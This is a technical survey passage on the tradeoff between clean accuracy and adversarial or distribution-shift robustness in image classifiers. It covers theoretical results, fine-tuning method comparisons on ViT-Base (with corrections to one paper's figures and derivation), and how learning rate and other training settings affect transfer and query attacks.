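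Tsipras and colleagues accept that no classifier in their example is both robust and very accurate. They also reject the common argument that human vision proves such classifiers exist for real images. People score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that gets its accuracy from fragile features will lose some of that accuracy when robust training stops it from using them.

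### The objection from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes do not overlap in real image data. They call a distribution r-separated if inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to all changes smaller than r. Such a change leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

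They then measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each test image, they found the closest training image from another class.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance from a test image to another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
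| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs of animals) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

All these distances are more than twice the budget. The distances between training images are too, except for a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. The Tsipras distribution is not separated, because its bell curves extend without limit and overlap, and because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff in image classification results from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

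The theorem requires separation across the whole distribution, but the measurements cover only finite samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A sample from the Tsipras distribution would pass the same test. With d = 900, η = 0.1 and a perturbation budget of 0.2, two inputs with opposite labels fail the test only if they are within 0.4 of each other in every feature. The chance of being that close is about 22% for one weak feature and about 1 in 10⁵⁹¹ for all 900. Any dataset of feasible size would therefore almost certainly look well separated, yet the limit on robust accuracy would still hold for new inputs.

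A classifier that exists may also be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy
- one learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy
- no learning method averages 51% or more robust accuracy across the family

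Yang and colleagues' own experiments are consistent with the tradeoff being a learning problem. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but 83.5% on the test images, where ordinary training reached 93.8%. Its robust accuracy was 50 points lower on the test images than on the training images. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. Because both measures improved, the earlier model had not reached the limit of what was possible. Clean accuracy was still about nine points lower than with ordinary training.

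### The objection from limited data

In the Tsipras construction, the conflict persists even with unlimited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, where a perfectly accurate and robust model exists but the training set is too small to identify it. The paper shows that adding altered training examples can then reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, even when every added example is labeled correctly.

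Their simplest example is a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features, a, b and c. The true rule is a + c, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, so it predicts c. The learner then gets an altered example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give ½a + ½b + c. The model has learned half of the real effect of a and an effect of b that doesn't exist.

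Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose a and b are uncorrelated, a² averages 1 across the population, and b² averages 10. The mean squared error then rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. If b² also averaged 1, the error would fall to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that an extra example never increases the clean error when all features vary equally and independently, when the training data cover every direction, or when it is the only example added and lies along one of the data's main directions of variation.

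They analyse a remedy called robust self-training. A developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then runs adversarial training on all the data. They prove that, for weighted-sum models with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's and its robust error equals its clean error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had earlier found that the method mostly removes the tradeoff in a simulation with a staircase-shaped function.

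Neural networks on CIFAR-10 came only part of the way. Robust self-training used 500,000 extra images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training alone lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Robust self-training lowers it by 3.4 points compared with ordinary training, or by 4.6 points compared with ordinary self-training on the same images. So a lack of data explains a good part of the gap at this budget, but not all. At a smaller budget, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training at every training set size that Raghunathan and colleagues tried.

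Their finding that the gap shrinks with more labelled data can hold alongside the opposite pattern reported by Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when examples were few and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for weak attacks, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, so both patterns can occur in the same setting. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, Min and colleagues prove that the gap persists even with unlimited data.

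### Two theorems from 2026

Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that a tradeoff can persist even with unlimited data, in a model that resembles current language models more closely. The model is a linear Transformer, which has a simplified attention mechanism, and it learns each new task from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

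In every task, the inputs form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each label, centred on μ and −μ. A random rotation makes each task different. The proof assumes that the attack moves the test input by less than the length of μ, which is too little to cancel the signal completely. It also assumes a smooth loss function of a common type and at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions that carry information about the label.

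Under these assumptions, adversarial training on enough tasks, with enough examples in each prompt, brings the robust error on new tasks close to the lowest any classifier could achieve. If ε > 0 and r ≥ 2, the clean error stays above its own minimum by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many tasks and examples. This gap disappears when r = 1.

The reason is how the best classifiers weight their inputs. If direction i separates the class centres by an amount proportional to μᵢ and has variance λᵢ, the most accurate classifier gives it a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ. The most robust one uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is 0 without an attack and grows with ε. If all the variances are equal, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the predictions stay the same. If they differ, the robust classifier relies less on the low-variance directions, which are the most informative for clean inputs.

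Take two directions with μ = (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 0.1, and an attack that can move an input a distance of 1.04, for which τ = 1.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 and 10 | 99.95% | 56.9% |
| Most robust | 0.5 and 0.91 | 99.3% | 71.8% |

Here 15 points of robust accuracy cost less than one point of clean accuracy, so even an unavoidable tradeoff can be cheap.

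Kumano also trained six-layer Transformers with ordinary attention to tell pairs of image classes apart. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the typical variation between runs.

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary from that of the Bayes classifier. They call closeness to the Bayes classifier "geometric accuracy". Their theorem covers two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. It assumes that the density of each class is continuous and that the gap in likelihood between the two labels grows at a steady rate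 as an input moves away from the Bayes classifier's boundary.

Within any bounded region, and for ε up to 1, the distance between the two classifiers is then at most

- C√ε, if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- Cε, if it is smooth

where the constant C depends on the data. With a smooth boundary, the cost in clean accuracy shrinks even faster than the distance. The two classifiers disagree only in a strip whose width is proportional to ε, and inside the strip the two labels are almost equally likely, so the worse choice adds few errors. Halving ε cuts the limit on the extra errors to about a quarter.

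This result is compatible with the Tsipras theorem. The strong feature in that theorem takes only the values +1 and −1, which violates the assumption of continuous densities. The Tsipras attack is also large enough to reverse the weak features completely, while a limit proportional to ε is informative mainly when ε is small. The Tsipras theorem covers every classifier, not only linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so the difference between the two results does not come from limits on the classifier's shape.

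For finite datasets, Morris and colleagues' result requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of input values. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is already on the order of 10¹⁵ examples. Fewer might suffice for real images, which fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

### From a chosen distribution to a domain model

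The Tsipras theorem shows that, for some data distributions, neither more data nor a larger network can make a model both accurate and robust. Whether a particular domain model faces this conflict depends on properties of its data that may not have been measured. One is the strength of the fragile features relative to the perturbation. With the same 900 weak features but a perturbation budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the classifier that averages them has 93.3% robust accuracy and 99.9% clean accuracy.

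Anyone fine-tuning a domain model would also have to check class separation in that domain. None of the four datasets that Yang and colleagues measured is medical, and they warn that curated benchmarks can give a false sense of security. Two patients with nearly identical X-rays can have different diagnoses, and then the classes overlap and no perfect classifier exists.

In the theorems on attacks, the size of a perturbation is a distance between lists of numbers, which suits pixels better than words. The underlying idea can still apply to text. For example, cardiologists at a hospital might write "myocardial infarction" where other staff write "heart attack", and the cardiologists' suspicions might prove right more often. The choice of term would then help predict the diagnosis. A model that gives the same answer for both terms would have to ignore that information and lose some clean accuracy,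 even though swapping the terms changes nothing about the patient.

For corruptions such as typing errors, Liu derives a simple relation between clean accuracy A, perturbed accuracy P and flip rate F:

P = A(1 − F) + (1 − A)F

It applies to two equally common answers if the corruption flips right and wrong answers equally often. At a flip rate of 10%, a model with 90% clean accuracy falls to 82% and one with 70% falls to 66%, so the more accurate model stays ahead. The order reverses only when the flip rate exceeds 50%. An attack doesn't meet the equal-flipping condition because it targets right answers.

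None of these proofs describes how a pretrained model changes during fine-tuning. They compare the best classifiers for different goals, or the end points of different training methods, so they apply to the tradeoff between training settings but leave open whether accuracy and robustness trade off as training proceeds. A model partway through fine-tuning may be far from all of these limits and could still gain or lose on both measures. The Tsipras model can be adapted to fine-tuning, and the controlled experiments in the next section test that version.

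## Controlled experiments on which parameters are updated and for how long

Li and colleagues looked for a tradeoff over the course of training by repeatedly testing models as they fine-tuned them with seven methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit, LoRA, Adapter, Compacter and (IA)³. Every run started from the same pretrained ViT-Base, a Transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

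They attacked models fine-tuned on five datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Caltech-256 (objects in 256 classes), CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). To test distribution shift, they used DomainNet, which has images in six styles, and trained on one style at a time. They fine-tuned 231 models, an average of three for each of the 77 pairings of method and training set, and ran about 2,100 tests under attack and 2,000 under shift.

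### A budget of one pixel level

The PGD attack in these experiments could change each pixel value by only one level (a budget of 1/255), whereas tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow eight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, uses the larger budget and lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the best adversarially trained one has 73.71% robust accuracy. None of the models that Li and colleagues tested had any adversarial training, so at 8/255 their robust accuracy would probably have been close to zero throughout training. The small budget makes changes during training visible, but a robust accuracy of 25% in this experiment is a far weaker result than 25% on the leaderboard.

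Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two models that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a database. On clean photographs, the models' first match was correct 84.2% and 87.9% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. When the attack could change each pixel by at most one level (a budget of 1/255), the first match was correct at most 0.2% of the time on any benchmark.

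### Robust accuracy rises, then falls

On Caltech-256, models trained with BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Their robust accuracy climbed to about 25% at around step 400, then declined steadily to about 10%, slightly more slowly for LoRA and Adapter. Li and colleagues report the same rise and fall for all seven methods, and that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy appears within the first three passes through the data.

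Robust accuracy rises mostly because the model is learning the task. Fine-tuning begins with an untrained final layer, so the model gets almost every image wrong at first, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The fall in robust accuracy is the evidence for a tradeoff over training. At step 400 clean accuracy was no higher than about 90%, so at least 25/90, or 28%, of the model's correct answers survived the attack, compared with only 10/90, or 11%, by the end.

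Li and colleagues interpret the fall in robust accuracy as support for their hypothesis that the model learns fragile features from the new data. They didn't measure the features directly, and their hypothesis wouldn't explain a fall under linear probing, which can't learn new features. If a linear probe's robust accuracy also falls, its final layer must be giving more weight to fragile features that the pretrained network already computes.

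*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) describes the same curve outside vision Transformers, in graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. On Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations, clean accuracy rose to a plateau while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for much larger fine-tuning datasets. Li and colleagues also tried Places365, which has about 1.8 million images, but clean accuracy reached only about 50% and robust accuracy about 5%, too low to show a trend.

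### Which parameters to update

Li and colleagues compared the methods by the area under each one's Pareto frontier, where larger is better.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | LoRA | Adapter | Compacter | (IA)³ | *Average* | *Best method's lead over the average* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.116 | 81.5% |
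| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 75.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.274 | 24.0% |
| CUB-200 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.111 | 34.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 57.5% |

The last two columns follow from the areas to their left, but they disagree with the paper's text. Li and colleagues write that BitFit leads by 75% on CIFAR-10 and 81.5% on CIFAR-100, and that Compacter leads by 57.5% on Caltech-256 and 24% on Stanford Dogs. The two figures in each pair are swapped. The dataset labels look right, because a single model with 90% clean and 10% robust accuracy, roughly where the Caltech-256 runs ended, has an area of 0.09, which is more than most methods have in the Stanford Dogs row. They also put full fine-tuning 20% below average on CIFAR-100,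 where the areas give 30%.

The correction matters to anyone who chooses a method by the size of its lead. On Caltech-256, Compacter's advantage over the average is less than half the figure in the paper's abstract, and BitFit trails Compacter by just 0.01.

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and that complex tasks call for changes to the layers that carry the most information, such as the attention layers. The areas only weakly support this. BitFit's area is within 0.01 of Compacter's on all three harder datasets, and 0.01 is the smallest difference visible in the table. There is also no measure of variation between runs. Location alone can't explain why Compacter's area on CUB-200 is about twice Adapter's, which is the lowest of all seven, because the Adapter and Compacter modules sat in the same places in the network.

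The more consistent patterns are that BitFit is first or a close second on all five datasets, full fine-tuning is below average on all five but never last, and linear probing is last on three. Even these patterns compare whole training recipes, because each method had its own learning rate, from 0.000005 to 0.0005. When Li and colleagues varied LoRA's rank, the adapters' size and the choice of layers to update, all the models had low robust accuracy at the end of training, with no consistent link to the number of trainable parameters. The methods therefore seem to differ mostly in the middle of training.

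The areas also suggest that the peaks in robust accuracy on Caltech-256 differed more than the round figure of 25% implies. If the ends of the frontier run straight to the axes, the area can't exceed the highest robust accuracy times the highest clean accuracy. BitFit's area of 0.33 would then require a peak robust accuracy above 33%. This fits Li and colleagues' remark that simpler methods such as BitFit reach higher peaks but lose robustness faster.

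### A linear model with a mistake in it

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect full fine-tuning to do badly. They adapt the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature and d weak ones, each with mean ηy and variance 1. The pretrained classifier gives every weak feature a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. Li and colleagues then ask how strong the weak features must be for the classifier to reach 99% accuracy, and get

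η ≥ 2.33/√(d + k)

where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99%. When k = d, which represents full fine-tuning, the requirement falls to 2.33/√(2d), about 29% less than with no fine-tuning. They infer that a fully fine-tuned model can get its accuracy from a larger number of weaker features, which makes it easier to attack.

The mistake is in the variance. The derivation adds a sum over d features to a sum over k features as if they were independent, but the k features appear in both. Each of them has a total weight of 2/d and so contributes 4/d² to the variance, while each of the other d − k features contributes 1/d². The score's mean is (d + k)η/d, as in the paper, but its variance is

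[4k + (d − k)]/d² = (d + 3k)/d²

and not (d + k)/d². The correct requirement is

η ≥ 2.33 √(d + 3k)/(d + k)

With d = 900, the two versions give:

| Features updated (k) | Required η in the paper | Required η after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| 300 | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| 900 | 0.055 | 0.078 |

The corrected requirement is highest at k = d/3, 6% above its starting value, and returns to exactly 2.33/√d at k = d. It returns because full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight. Doubling every weight can't make the classifier easier to attack, since the sign of the score, and therefore every answer, stays the same.

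Even with the variance corrected, the argument fails because the pretrained classifier gives the strong feature a weight of zero. It relies entirely on fragile features before fine-tuning, whereas the hypothesis is that it starts with robust ones. A model closer to the hypothesis would start with the strong feature alone, which is right 95% of the time, and fine-tuning would gradually add c times the average of the weak features. With 900 weak features, η = 0.1 and an attack of size 0.2, clean and robust accuracy are both 95% at c = 0. Clean accuracy rises to 97.5% at c = 10 and 99.7% at c = 20, while robust accuracy falls to 47.5% and then 6.3%. This toy model loses robustness as it gains accuracy, but it is only an illustration and can't be used to rank fine-tuning methods. The measured curves and areas don't depend on either model.

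### Other networks and other starting points

All of these measurements come from one pretrained network. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) tested three others, the convolutional networks ResNet50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. It fine-tuned each on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 60 epochs (passes through the data), then applied PGD, the one-step attack FGSM, and random noise, with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. It concludes that which network is most robust depends on the dataset.

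However, their attack figures look unreliable. ResNet50 had 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but no more than 51.2% under random noise at any budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about a quarter of one pixel level, and random noise that faint should hardly affect a network. Something else, such as a mismatch in how the images were prepared, may have lowered the scores.

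At the other extreme, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 on the same scale can turn every image the same plain grey, which would reduce any classifier's accuracy to about 10% on ten equally common classes. MobileNet's lowest score under PGD on MNIST was 69.6%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking that an attack with no limit always succeeds, because if it doesn't, the tester is applying it incorrectly. On both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, DenseNet's scores under random noise and FGSM are also identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for such different procedures.

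The evaluation by John and Behmanush couldn't confirm or contradict the Caltech-256 curve even if its figures were sound, because it covers only one point in each run and doesn't compare fine-tuning methods.

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, 2024) provides better evidence that the ranking of methods isn't universal. When the starting network was already robust from adversarial pretraining, linear probing beat both full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods on some datasets. A linear probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so it makes sense that how well it does depends on how robust those features are.

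The training objective can change the ranking too. Kira and colleagues fine-tuned a place-recognition model on adversarial examples and compared versions with some of its early blocks frozen. They scored each version by its average accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 4/255, considering only those that had lost no more than five points of clean accuracy. In these short runs of 12 epochs, the score was at most 0.15% with four or eight blocks frozen and 35.4% with none frozen. A network without robust features apparently had to change throughout to acquire them, so the advantage of small updates in ordinary fine-tuning may disappear once training includes attacks.

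### Accuracy under distribution shift levels off

Li and colleagues found no comparable conflict under distribution shift. They fine-tuned on one DomainNet style, such as clip art, and tested on the other five. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose at first and then levelled off below ordinary test accuracy. Both accuracies dipped slightly after the model converged, which Li and colleagues attributed to ordinary overfitting.

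The ranking of methods also changed. Full fine-tuning had the highest average peak accuracy under shift (73%), and linear probing had the lowest (61%). A developer worried about new kinds of images would therefore have reason to choose full fine-tuning, even though it performed below average under attack on every dataset.

Models fine-tuned on real photographs, the style closest to the pretraining data, averaged only 64% under shift, while those fine-tuned on quick drawings averaged 72%. This surprising difference may come from the design of the test. Each model was tested only on styles it hadn't trained on, so the models trained on photographs had to classify quick drawings, while those trained on quick drawings did not.

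Robustness under shift also rises and falls when it is defined as effective robustness, the amount by which accuracy under shift exceeds what clean accuracy predicts. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested pretrained image models after every epoch and found that effective robustness grew during fine-tuning, peaked and then shrank. On ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, it had vanished by the end. Clean accuracy and accuracy under shift both kept rising throughout, so a model stopped at the peak would be worse on both test sets than one trained to the end. The peak may be partly due to the choice of baseline, since Andreassen and colleagues predicted accuracy under shift from a single test set, a practice that Shi and colleagues later corrected.

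### What early stopping would buy

On Caltech-256, stopping when robust accuracy peaks, around step 400, would raise its final value from about 10% to 25%. It would also lower final clean accuracy by up to about 10 points, because on the three harder datasets robust accuracy fell mainly while clean accuracy gained its last 10 points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable over the last two points of clean accuracy, so stopping slightly early would improve it little.

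Early stopping is not a defence against adversarial attacks. Even at its peak robustness, the Caltech-256 model fails on about three-quarters of images when an attacker can change each pixel value by one level, and it would fail on more under a stronger attack or a larger perturbation budget. Early stopping would probably not help with distribution shift, because accuracy there had not yet started to fall.

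A developer would also have to find the peak by attacking a whole set of images at every check. Those images must be separate from the final test set, because choosing the best of many saved versions on the test images would exaggerate the gain.

Kira and colleagues set a maximum acceptable loss of clean accuracy in advance, discard every saved version that exceeds it, and keep the most robust of the rest. They measure the loss relative to the pretrained model, which can already do the task. For a model that has to learn a new task, the natural reference is its clean accuracy at the end of fine-tuning. The limit holds only for data like the validation data. In their experiments with adversarial training, versions chosen to lose at most 5 points on the validation images lost between 17 and 24 points on two benchmarks with large changes of season or lighting.

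Stopping early also helps in adversarial training, but for a different reason than the one Li and colleagues propose. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust error on test images was 8.2 points higher at the end of training than at its lowest on CIFAR-10, and 22.8 points higher on ImageNet. Li and colleagues' models never trained on attacks, whereas adversarially trained models keep getting better at resisting attacks on the training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

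Another option is to stop training some layers before the rest. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained image models from scratch and found that the first few layers responded most consistently to clean and corrupted versions of an image early in training. They froze those layers early and kept training the others. For a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of images with noise, blur and similar damage, from 39.2% to 42.5%. In a smaller test, they varied the freezing point between epoch 0 and epoch 40, and earlier freezing worked slightly better. Layers frozen at epoch 0 haven't learned anything yet, so the benefit may come more from limiting what the layers learn later than from preserving what they have already learned. A pretrained model's first layers are already trained when fine-tuning begins,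 so freezing them would preserve whatever robustness or fragility pretraining left there.

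## Experiments on learning rate and other training settings

Li and colleagues gave each fine-tuning method its own learning rate, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the rate. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move at each training step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, one step is

v ← μv + g + λw
w ← w − ηv

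Here w is a weight and g is its gradient, the rate at which the error rises as w increases, averaged over a batch of B training examples. Momentum, μ, carries over part of the previous step. Weight decay, λ, pulls each weight towards zero, whatever its pretrained value was.

The effects of these settings overlap. If the gradient stays constant, momentum with coefficient μ makes each step 1/(1 − μ) times as long, so raising μ from 0.9 to 0.99 is much like raising the learning rate tenfold. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of steps in each pass through the data to a quarter, so at the same learning rate the weights usually move less.

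### How a setting could change robustness

A training setting could affect a fine-tuned model's robustness by changing how far the weights move from their pretrained values. Many developers fine-tune with Adam, a version of SGD that rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, per step. Over 1,000 steps, a weight can move by about 0.01 at η = 0.00001 and by about 1 at η = 0.001. The higher rate gives training far more room to replace pretrained features, whether robust or fragile.

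The learning rate also limits how sharply the error can curve at the point where training settles. Suppose the error near its minimum is ½hw², where h is the curvature and w is the weight's distance from the minimum. The gradient is hw, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w, which shrinks towards zero only if ηh is below 2. Training can therefore settle only where h is below 20 at η = 0.1, or below 2,000 at η = 0.001.

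An attacker changes the input, not the weights, so robustness depends on how sharply the error curves around an input. This curvature is related to the error's curvature around the weights, because a layer computes Wx and a small change to x can have the same effect as a small change to W. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured the curvature around 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as they lowered the learning rate.

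This relationship has exceptions. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) points out that rescaling a network's weights can make the same function look flat or sharp. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes the curvature with respect to the weights but leaves every output, and therefore the robustness, unchanged. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, yet the resulting models were often more robust to perturbations on average.

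### Opposite effects on two kinds of attack

In their main experiments, Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained every network from scratch rather than fine-tuning. Starting from a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and batch size of 128, they changed one setting at a time and averaged three runs for each value.

They attacked 1,000 test images in two ways, both with a budget of 8/255. For the transfer attack, in which the attacker has no access to the target model, they built adversarial examples against ten substitute networks of various designs with default settings. For the query attack, they submitted altered images to the target up to 500 times, using its output scores to decide what to try next.

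The table shows the results for a single network and for an ensemble, which averages the outputs of three networks, each trained on a different third of the data.

| Learning rate | Single network: clean | Single: transfer attack | Single: query attack | Ensemble: clean | Ensemble: transfer attack | Ensemble: query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
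| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

Zimmer and Karame report that lower learning rates improve robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points and that higher ones improve robustness to query attacks by up to 28 points. Both maximum gains come from the ensemble in the table. Lowering its learning rate from 0.4 to 0.001 raised its accuracy under the transfer attack from 2% to 66%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Raising its learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 raised its accuracy under the query attack from 20% to 48%, while clean accuracy rose from 75% to 92%.

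Whether the learning rate creates a robustness-accuracy tradeoff therefore depends on the attack. Choosing a learning rate to resist transfer attacks lowers clean accuracy. Against query attacks, clean and robust accuracy mostly rise together. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain in robust accuracy, because the ensemble's robust accuracy also rose as a share of its clean accuracy, from 27% to 52%.

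The two attacks respond differently because they depend on different properties of the target. An example built against a substitute fools the target only if the same change raises the error of both models, so their input gradients must point in similar directions. Zimmer and Karame measured this similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the median similarity was around 0.25 with targets trained at high learning rates and approached 0 as the target's learning rate fell.

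A query attack works on the target directly, so sharp curvature helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker needs to raise the error by 1, and moving the image a distance t raises it by t + ½ht², where h is the curvature. The attacker then has to move the image a distance of 1 when h = 0, but only 0.5 when h = 4.

The gain against transfer attacks may depend on what the attacker knows. All ten substitutes used the default settings, which favours targets with unusual settings. An attacker who guessed that the target was fine-tuned with a low learning rate could train substitutes the same way, and the protection might then be much weaker.

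A high score against one of these attacks doesn't establish worst-case robustness either, because true robust accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two scores. For the single network, the lower score is 13% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 0% at 0.1.

### Weight decay, momentum and batch size

The other settings had less consistent effects. These are the results for a single network:

| Setting changed | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
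|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 26% to 34% |
| Weight decay 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Momentum 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Batch size 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

The first row gives a range because the default settings appear in all four sweeps, with a different query score each time. Differences of a few points in the last column therefore mean little.

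Like a low learning rate, very low weight decay and very large batches improved robustness to transfer attacks. The curvature explanation fits the query attack less well. Strong weight decay should make a network smoother and harder to attack, but at a weight decay of 0.01 the query score fell to 16%, probably because the network no longer fitted the task well.

Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of settings for ones that resisted both attacks. The best single network had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. It used a batch size of 1,024, a weight decay of about 0.00002 and a learning rate of 0.13. That learning rate is slightly above the default, so robustness to transfer attacks doesn't require a low one. Adversarial training scored 69% under the transfer attack and 68% under the query attack with almost the same clean accuracy,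 so tuning these settings is a much weaker defence.

The tradeoff was also worse on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12%.

Fine-tuned models may not follow the same pattern. A low learning rate keeps a network close to its initial weights, which are random when it is trained from scratch but already work when it is fine-tuned. If the pretrained weights are public, an attacker can use them to build a substitute model. A low learning rate would then keep the target similar to the substitute, which could make transfer attacks easier.

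### Mistaking the learning rate for the method

In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) adapted a CLIP model to two datasets, EuroSAT (satellite images) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (photographs of cat and dog breeds), using full fine-tuning and LoRA with rank 8. Xia tested each combination of dataset and method at the same four learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00005, with five runs per rate, for 80 runs in total.

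After fine-tuning, Xia tested how well each model could still classify CIFAR-100 images by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a bus". The original CLIP model scored 60.2%. This test measures how much general ability a model keeps after fine-tuning, not its accuracy on perturbed images. A low score may overstate the damage, because a model can retain useful image features that no longer match the captions.

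| Model fine-tuned on Pets | Accuracy on Pets | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, average of four rates | 88.9% | 8.5% |
| LoRA, average of four rates | 70.8% | 58.0% |
| Full fine-tuning at its best rate, 0.00001 | 91.2% | 5.0% |
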